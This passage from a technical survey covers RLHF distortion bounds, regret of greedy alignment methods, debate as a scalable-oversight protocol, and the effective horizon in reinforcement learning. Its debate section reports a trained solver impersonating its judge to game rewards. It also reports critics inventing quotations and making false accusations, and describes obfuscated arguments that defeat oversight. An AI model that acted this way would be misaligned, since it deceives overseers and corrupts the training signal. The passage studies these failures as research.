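β is called the temperature, although a higher β makes choices less random. If a user comparing the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1 percent of the time, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

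RLHF fits one set of scores to everybody's comparisons, as if a single user had made them all. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain the result when users disagree. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can have any score. The best-fitting scores must then predict every answer's average win rate correctly, since otherwise a small change to some score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking method is called the *Borda rule*, and it tends to favour answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

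A high win rate does not imply a high average utility, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. A user who vastly prefers one answer chooses it not much more often than a user with a fairly strong preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose in this way. A method's *distortion* is the best average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations of users. Any limit on KL divergence applies to both policies. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

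Some distortion is unavoidable. Take β = 4.6, and suppose that 2.3 percent of users get utility 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from A. The enthusiasts almost always choose A, and the rest choose against it only slightly more often than not. The two effects cancel, so that every pair of answers splits the users evenly. A's average utility is 0.023, about 2.3 times that of any other answer, but if each user makes only one comparison the data contain no trace of this. With many answers to choose from, guessing will rarely find A. Gölz and colleagues turn this construction into a lower bound that applies to every method:

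distortion ≥ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4.6 the right-hand side is 2.34.

### RLHF against Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* does not use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, averaged over users, against those of any other policy within the KL limit, including the policy with the highest average utility. To get from win rates to utilities, Gölz and colleagues enclose the Bradley-Terry curve between two straight lines. One has the slope of the curve at its centre, where it is steepest, and the other has the average slope from the centre to the end of the range. Because the lines are straight, an average win rate can be converted into a bound on average utilities. The steeper slope divided by the shallower one is then an upper bound on the distortion of Nash learning. This ratio equals the lower bound, so no method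 that uses one comparison per user can have a lower distortion.

Without a KL limit, RLHF returns the answer with the best Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, which is 5.5 for β = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for RLHF that is strictly above 2.34, which is the kind of evidence needed to rank the two methods. When β is large, this lower bound approaches β, or twice the distortion of Nash learning. The same bounds apply to direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

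With a KL limit the difference can be much larger. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers:

- A small minority gets utility 1 from B and nothing from A or C.
- The majority gets 1 from C, 1/β from A and nothing from B.
- Nearly all comparisons involve C, which usually wins.
- The reference policy almost never gives C, and the KL limit is too strict to change that, so the trained policy can only choose between A and B.

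A has a much higher average utility than B. But the reward model learns about A and B mainly from how often they beat C, and the minority's strong preference for B can lift it slightly above A on that measure. RLHF then outputs B almost every time. For β = 10, this happens if the minority is one user in 5,000 and C appears about 22,000 times as often as A or B in the comparison data. The average utility of A is 0.1 and that of B is 0.0002, so RLHF loses a factor of 500, while the bound for Nash learning is 5. For β = 4.6, RLHF loses a factor of about 5 if the minority is 4.2 percent of users and C appears 99 times as often as A or B, while the bound is 2.34. The loss grows exponentially with β, but in this construction it is not catastrophic at the temperature that Gölz and colleagues use to put their own guarantee in perspective.

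They noted that the example relies on a large difference between the distribution of answers in the comparison data and the reference policy, and left open what happens if the two are the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this difference for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions is at most B, then the distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. If the distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to β.

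| Method and conditions | Distortion for large β | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
| Nash learning, any KL limit and any comparison data | about β/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, no KL limit | at least about β, at most proportional to β² | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, KL limit, mismatched data | can be exponential in β | Gölz and colleagues |
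| RLHF, KL limit, the two answers in a pair not drawn independently | can be unlimited, whatever β is | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF with clipped rewards, mismatch at most B | proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors | Oko and colleagues |
| RLHF with clipped rewards, no mismatch | at most proportional to β | Oko and colleagues |

Nash learning still ranks first in this table, but the size of its advantage depends on how developers collect their data. If they sample the answers for comparison from the reference policy, the proven difference shrinks from an exponential to a constant factor. If they reuse comparisons of answers from very different models, the mismatch with the reference policy may be large. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and concludes that user diversity alone does not usually make RLHF break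 down.

Ranking methods by distortion compares their worst cases, and each method has a different worst case. The order can be reversed for a particular population. Take β = 4.6 again, with no KL limit and three answers that appear equally often in the comparisons. Suppose that 55 percent of users value the answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other 45 percent value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The first answer beats the second in 50.4 percent of comparisons and the third in 59 percent, so Nash learning always gives the first, for an average utility of 0.55. RLHF gives the second, which has by far the best Borda score because it nearly always beats the third, and achieves an average utility of 0.725. This is an ordinary population, and a developer who chose Nash learning for its better guarantee would have made these users worse off on average.

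Collecting more comparisons from each user may be a better remedy than changing the algorithm. The lower bound that applies to every method assumes one comparison per user. With more than one, it applies only to methods that, like RLHF and Nash learning, avoid answers that lose to every alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per user are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then directly maximize average utility or a fairer objective. The bound is therefore useful to anyone deciding what data to collect, even if they don't plan to use Nash learning.

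### Regret of greedy methods

Methods can also be compared by their *regret*, the reward that a learner loses compared with the best policy available. *Greedy* alignment methods fit a reward model to the comparisons collected so far and adjust the reference policy to it with the usual KL penalty. Online versions then draw the next answers for comparison from the adjusted policy and repeat. These methods don't account for uncertainty about the rewards. More cautious methods use optimistic reward estimates for uncertain answers to encourage exploration, or pessimistic estimates when learning from a fixed dataset.

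*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the greedy method's total regret after T rounds grows no faster than log T. With a fixed dataset, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε is enough to reduce regret to ε. Earlier papers had proved the same rates for optimistic and pessimistic methods. Greedy sampling can match them because the KL penalty, with bounded rewards, keeps the probability of every answer within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy, so the learner keeps seeing every kind of answer. Equal upper bounds do not prove that the methods perform equally well, but in the paper's experiments the greedy method matched the others within statistical error.

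Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, starts from the observation that even these rates seem pessimistic compared with the results people get in practice. Kang argues that this is partly because of what the rates measure. Suppose two answers have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equally often, and the penalty has weight 1. The best policy under the penalty gives the better answer 73 percent of the time. A learner that estimates the rewards as 0.5 and 0 gives it only 62 percent of the time, so it has positive regret. Yet its estimates already rank the answers correctly. If developers use the reward model only to pick the top answer, as in best-of-n, the remaining error in the probabilities may not matter.

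Kang therefore studies *temperature-zero regret*, which is the reward lost by always taking the answer that the learned reward model ranks highest. (This temperature refers to the randomness of the policy and has nothing to do with β.)

| | Whole policy | Top answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Online, total regret after T rounds | at most proportional to log T | at most a constant |
| Fixed dataset, regret with n comparisons | at most proportional to 1/n | falls exponentially with n |
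| Fixed dataset, comparisons needed for regret ε | proportional to 1/ε | proportional to log(1/ε) |

Under the criterion in the first column, cutting the guaranteed regret to a tenth takes ten times as many comparisons. Under the other, it takes a fixed number of additional ones. Both columns describe the same algorithm. Someone who took one rate from each column and attached them to two different methods would see a large advantage where there may be none. (The exponential rate also had a precedent in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024).)

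The change of criterion accounts for only part of the improvement, since Kang's theorems also rest on several assumptions:

- The true reward function is realizable, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two answers.
- The class of reward functions is *compact* and its members are continuous, so that a finite number of them can approximate all the others to any given accuracy.
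- For every reward function in the class, and not only the true one, the best answer to practically every prompt is ahead of all others by at least some fixed margin.
- The learner finds the exact best fit to the data each time.

The exponential rate comes mainly from the margin. Together with compactness, the margin implies that a reward function either picks the best answer practically every time or loses at least some fixed amount, and that any function that loses this amount also fits the comparisons noticeably worse. The probability that such a function still fits the data best by chance falls exponentially as data accumulate. Without a margin, the learner could keep making smaller and smaller mistakes.

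Kang defends the margin because people cannot reliably tell apart answers whose rewards are nearly equal. But this seems a reason to expect near-ties, especially in open-ended text. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and it would be odd if one wording always beat the rest by a fixed amount. A weaker condition that treated near-ties as equally good might be more realistic, but it would need a different theorem.

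The constants also make it hard to choose a method by these rates. Suppose that people compare two answers at a time, that rewards lie between −1 and 1 after centring, and that the KL penalty has weight 1. Suppose also that every reward function that ranks a seriously wrong answer highest fits the comparisons worse by at least 0.1 in average log loss, which is a large difference, since pure guessing has a loss of 0.69. The bound for a fixed dataset then exceeds the largest possible regret until there are at least 64,000 comparisons. For online learning, the "constant" that limits total regret is more than 460 million times the largest loss possible in one round, so the bound is vacuous for any run of fewer than 460 million rounds. A bound proportional to log T could easily be stronger at every T that matters.

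In Kang's simulation, learning was far faster. The task had six possible answers and 25 unknown parameters, and the online learner had almost stopped making mistakes before round 100. With up to 1,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in regret (R² = 0.875), compared with 65.6% for a curve proportional to 1/n. Kang generated candidate problems until one had a large enough margin under the true rewards, which took 47 attempts. The margin assumption still fails for the class as a whole, because the class includes a reward function under which all six answers tie, so Kang offers the simulation as an illustration. It supports the idea that picking the top answer is easier than recovering the whole policy, but it does not show whether the theorem's assumptions are the reason.

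### Where upper and lower bounds nearly meet

Bounds can rank two methods if an upper bound for one is below a lower bound for the other, both bounds are on the quantity developers care about, and the cases that separate the methods could plausibly arise in practice. Sometimes the same kind of evidence shows that methods differ little.

Aouad and colleagues provide an example. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. The developers have M comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, which knows nothing about the rewards. Whatever method they use, the average gain in true reward is at most

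σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The term with K limits how far any policy can shift towards good answers. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developers know nothing about the rest. The gain grows slowly with more data because the highest of k independent normal rewards exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log k).

For the lower bound, the researchers choose about √(2M) answers, compare every pair among them, and maximize the resulting proxy reward within the KL limit. When M and K are large, this method gains nearly σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}), and for a fixed p the upper bound is at most √2 times as large. Within this model, no method can beat this one by more than about 41 percent when M and K are large. This limit applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could test. The result also implies that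 raising the KL limit far above log(pM) has no further benefit and may lead to overoptimization.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. With the smallest of these, a curve based on √(log M) had an R² of 0.992 for the best reward that best-of-n achieved, and 0.991 for an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A curve proportional to √M, plus a constant, reached only 0.803. A curve based on log M fit almost as well as the one based on √(log M), with an R² of 0.990, though the square root's advantage was clearer with the larger reward models. The theory's least realistic assumption is that the rewards of different answers are independent, since real reward models learn about one answer from others like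 it. But the theory treats rewards as random draws, so its upper bound does not depend on a population contrived to make one method fail, as the exponential distortion of RLHF does.

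## Does a proof about ideal debaters say what real debaters will do?

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate* is a proposal for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) supported the idea with a theorem about debaters who play perfectly, but much of the research since then has been about debaters who play imperfectly.

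The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both sides choose their moves well, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching them play one game.

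### The theorem

Irving and colleagues' proof about debate replaces the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer questions in the class *P*. If an AI system proposes a solution for the program to check, the program can also answer questions in *NP*, such as large Sudoku puzzles, where a completed grid is easy to check but may be hard to find. Each further reply from an opponent moves debate up one level in this hierarchy of classes. When the number of statements can be any polynomial in the question's length, debate reaches *PSPACE*, the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go that limits the number of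 turns.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any such problem as "Is there a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge accepts?" This is the same as asking whether the first debater can force a win.

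Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
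| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have divided her totals differently, but a wrong total always leaves at least one wrong half for Bob to pick. The judge only has to do some addition and test a single number. There are 2^1,000 numbers up to 1,000 bits long, but the debate takes only about 1,000 rounds.

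Bob's task is much harder than the judge's. In the 1,000-bit case, he has to know how many primes are in a range of 2^999 numbers, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^500 steps. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. It assumes that they play optimally, so training would have to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about the final statement. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and treat the claim about lying as an empirical question.

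The 2020 blog post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that if we count only the answers that a polynomial-time judge can verify, debate reaches NP instead of PSPACE. Going beyond NP therefore requires trusting that the debaters have played optimally.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played all the roles. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question and the other a wrong one. Some questions were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

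Many of the dishonest tactics had remedies. When debaters were evasive, the researchers made them state explicit claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim. When debaters used ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, the researchers introduced *cross-examination*, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate went on. (For ideal debaters, cross-examination raises the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains it.)

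Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can break a wrong answer into many plausible claims, at least one of which is false, without knowing which one. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the flaw either. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with two large prime factors that nobody is known to have found. The honest side uses a standard test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest side picks some number X and claims RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which could factor the number.

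Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because the judge could see that looking for factors is much harder than checking a proof about the test. In the physics debates the difference was less obvious. As far as they could tell, for every question they had been studying, they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

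The assumption of unlimited computing power failed. A debater who could search the entire argument would find the false claim and win. Nobody had expected real debaters to do this, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a debater's expertise would guide it to the flaw without a search. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*. These are the conclusions that a single untrusted party can prove to a polynomial-time judge who can use random numbers, so little of the theorem's advantage over ordinary checking remains.

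### Repairing the theorem

A 2024 protocol called *doubly-efficient debate* does not assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Both debaters can predict how a person would judge each step, so Bob can find any error by reading through the argument. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

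The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument out. A model may answer quickly using a learned shortcut, even though justifying the answer in human terms would take an argument as long as its training data. Expanding just the disputed step avoids most of that writing if Bob can tell which step is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full version has a million steps, while the top level and one expanded step come to only 2,000. If Bob can't find the wrong step, which is the obfuscation problem again, he has to expand all 1,000.

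*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error, and is negative if she gets the direction wrong. The protocol dates from 2025, but the main theorem of the first version was wrong, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

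Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 99 percent. If Alice picks one at random and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so the flaw no longer helps her.

The theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice does well, and *soundness* means that a dishonest one does not. With d levels of subclaims,

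average reward of an honest Alice ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does

average reward of any Alice ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, against a suitable Bob

where η is a small number that a more powerful Bob can make smaller. For completeness, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*: if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Otherwise Bob could be badly wrong about the main claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would have no large error to point to. Soundness does not require stability, so the protocol may reject a true claim with an unstable argument but does not reward false ones.

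To see what ρ measures, suppose a claim is true if most of nine published studies support it, and six do. The majority is lost only if at least two of those six are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong ones is 6ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 3ε, and ρ is 3. For a proof with nine steps that must all be correct, ρ is 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their Bob as needing computation comparable to Alice's, but the bound they prove can be enormous. For example, a debate might have five levels of such majority votes, with 59,049 claims at the bottom. If η is small enough to separate honest from dishonest play with a tolerance of 5 percent, the bound allows Bob a circuit with about 6 × 10^18 parts, multiplied by the length of the question and a constant factor. Each part may consult Alice's model. A much smaller Bob may be good enough,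 but the theorem does not guarantee it. The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find Bob, because it constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a protocol with much better numbers. The paper uses the fact that ρ equals a known quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. If each subclaim is given a weight, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, the fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With the nine studies, each of the six supporting ones gets a weight of ½, for a total of 3.

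The weights also give Bob a strategy. He first checks that Alice's argument is stable enough, and wins immediately if it isn't. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she got wrong must form a sensitive block, so with nine studies Bob picks one of them at least a third of the time.

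Over five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 243 (3^5) chance of exposing a wrong answer. Repeating it 727 times gives a 95 percent chance of catching the error and takes 727 human judgements, whereas checking everything would take 59,049. If the levels are nine-step proofs, ρ^5 is also 59,049, so debate saves no judgements. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every protocol of this kind in which the judge only answers questions. In the example with studies, any such protocol that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 219 judgements if the claims at the bottom are all different. The upper bound is therefore about 3.3 times the lower bound, which is unusually close for this field.

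### From unlimited power to stable arguments

| Protocol | Assumption it drops | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Unlimited computing power | An argument written out in full, in steps a person can judge |
| Prover-estimator debate | An argument written out in full | A stable argument whose parts Alice can answer, and a Bob adapted to Alice |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | A Bob adapted to Alice | A stable argument whose parts Alice can answer |

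Each protocol weakens one idealization, but the assumptions about the judge change least. Doubly-efficient debate can handle a judge whose answers vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an open problem.

Stability is a better assumption than unlimited power because it could be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to hold with a small ρ in empirical science and in law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. They expect trouble with mathematical proofs and suggest using software to check the steps. In the physics debates of 2020, however, Barnes and Christiano noted that even the honest arguments could fail if any one of many claims was wrong. Arguments like these have a high ρ, so the new protocols would either reject them or take about as long as checking everything.

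Nobody seems to have measured ρ for arguments that people or language models actually make. Measuring it looks feasible for small arguments. Nine subclaims can be true or false in 512 combinations, so researchers could ask a judge what follows from each one and calculate ρ from the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often stable arguments exist in practice.

### Debates between language models

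Most experiments with language models test simpler premises, such as whether a critic helps a weak judge at all. The results used to be discouraging. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

Newer models do better under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of that model criticize the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. They compared this with letting the solver defend its answer unopposed. The critic improved the judge's score, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference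 in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this condition as a hypothesis.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in the experiments, but the theorem depends on them. An answer with a single critique reaches only two levels above P, and reaching PSPACE requires further replies.

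Model judges may also be poor substitutes for human ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, whose judgements improved after debates. Results were mixed when models were the judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, but the fall was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

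All these experiments leave out training, when debaters can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its answers, and its accuracy later declined while its reward kept rising.

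The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic trained alongside it, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the solver was trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The critic could therefore easily persuade this judge that a true answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Adding a round of rebuttal then helped, though it had made no difference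 with the stronger judge.

They also looked for signs of an equilibrium by playing earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other. After about 40 percent of training, win rates were fairly stable and the strategies did not appear to cycle. But the critic had not settled into the honest play that Irving and colleagues hoped for. It rarely conceded, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often quibbled about the wording of the problem. In a separate test with access to the correct answers, a critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

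Prover-estimator debate itself has had a much smaller trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages, with stronger models judging the final claims. The estimator's accuracy in the main experiment stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with the way language models learn. But the prover's KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, so it had barely begun to learn the game, which could explain the results more simply. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that small models can fail to meet the theorem's conditions, but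 it provides little evidence about models that do meet them.

Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. did not try to create arguments whose flaws neither side could find, so the problem that motivated the newer theorems remains largely untested in trained models.

### Complexity classes as evidence

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares proposals by the complexity class each one reaches. Training a model to imitate a person reaches P, debate reaches PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP. Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. If messages can contain pointers to other text, it reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in finite time. As a ranking of methods for practical use, this comparison would have the same faults as those in the previous section, because the classes are lower bounds on what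 each proposal could do under optimal play.

Two very different protocols can also reach the same class. By a classical theorem, a single untrusted prover with no opponent can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of protocol needs access to the judge's inner workings, which makes it implausible for human judgement. The reason to prefer debate is therefore that it narrows a disagreement down to something a person can check. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, accordingly covers when oversight protocols have desirable equilibria, when they are impossible and how large their errors can be.

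One commenter on the 2020 post objected to arguments from equilibrium in general. The commenter argued that these proposals would solve problems outside P at equilibrium (assuming P ≠ PSPACE), but that we cannot build machines that solve such problems. No machine we build would therefore be at equilibrium, so safety arguments about equilibrium would not establish that it is safe.

Another commenter replied that the classes are only an analogy. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from an NP-complete family but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. On this reading, the theorems illustrate how a protocol could strengthen a weak ability, and knowing what would happen under optimal play is still useful.

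That seems right about what the theorems mean, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety. Answering that requires guarantees that hold under imperfect play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one for approximate equilibria. In the example with five levels of studies, it guarantees that Alice's error rate stays below 5 percent if neither side could gain more than about 0.000014 in average reward by changing strategy. For comparison, the reward in the final round alone can be as high as 1. Fairly stable win rates are far too weak as evidence to show that play is this close to equilibrium.

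Li and colleagues' protocol is less demanding, because honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But in the same example, the guarantee allows a dishonest Alice to win up to 242 debates out of 243, while an honest Alice wins them all. Honesty may therefore raise her win rate by only 0.4 percentage points, unless developers run hundreds of debates for each answer. A judge who slightly favors long or confident arguments could easily reverse that incentive.

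## Which theoretical results have predicted what trained systems do?

Nobody has yet shown that trained debaters play the way the debate theorems assume. For some other theorems, researchers have compared measurements of trained systems with what the theory implies. A match is strong evidence only if the theorists made the prediction before they saw the data, because it is easy to build a theory around known results. The measurement must also have had a real chance of contradicting the prediction, and rival theories should have predicted something different. It matters too whether the prediction still holds when the theorem's assumptions fail.

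The predictions below concern how long reinforcement learning takes, whether a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated data, and how much a strong model can improve on a weak teacher.

### How long reinforcement learning takes

Suppose that an agent takes ten actions in a row, with four options each time, and that the same actions always have the same result. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved how long it can take to find the best policy in such an environment. With A actions to choose from and T steps per episode, some algorithm has at least an even chance of finding it within

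T × ⌈A^T / 2⌉ timesteps

where a timestep is a single action. In the example, this is 5,242,880 timesteps. For any algorithm there is also an environment of this size in which it needs at least 5,242,870, so the bound could hardly be tighter. The hard case works like a combination lock: one sequence of actions out of about a million earns a reward, and the others give no clue.

Most environments that people care about are much easier than this. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions, the formula gives about 10^25 timesteps. Two standard algorithms, PPO (which developers have also used for RLHF) and DQN, each find an optimal policy in under 1.5 million timesteps.

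Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments, to find out what makes an environment easy. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 simple gridworlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They used a program to list every state of each environment, sometimes tens of millions, and record where each action leads. They could then calculate theoretical bounds exactly for environments that researchers actually use.

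The data contained a surprise. Imagine that the agent considers each available action and asks how much reward would follow, on average, if it then played randomly for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest average is optimal. PPO usually succeeds in these environments and usually fails in the others:

| | PPO finds an optimal policy within 5 million timesteps | PPO does not |
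|---|---|---|
| Choosing by random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Choosing by random play is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 percent of the environments with this property and 29 percent of those without it. Predicting PPO's success from the property alone would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always predicting success.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a bound by analysing a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step, GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions m times, finishing each episode with random actions, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward. This requires T² × A^k × m timesteps in total. The *effective horizon*, H, is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With those values of k and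 m, the total is T² × A^H.

In the environment with four actions and ten steps, suppose that looking one action ahead (k = 1) with 16 random episodes per action is enough. Then H is 1 + log₄ 16 = 3, and GORP needs 6,400 timesteps instead of 5.2 million. For the combination lock, H is about as large as T, because random play almost never finds the reward. If every correct action earns a reward, H barely grows with T, even when the agent receives all of those rewards at the end of the episode, because random play continues to the end and collects them.

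For the 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 184 million timesteps. This is more than 100 times too high, but lower than the worst-case figure by a factor of about 10^17.

### Comparing the effective horizon with older bounds

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated this bound and four others for every environment in BRIDGE and compared them with the number of timesteps that PPO and DQN needed. One older bound multiplies the number of states by A and T, and comes from algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states. Another uses the *covering length*, the number of episodes in which random play is likely to try every action in every state. A third uses the *effective planning window*, the number of steps ahead that an agent has to consider rewards if it ignores everything later.

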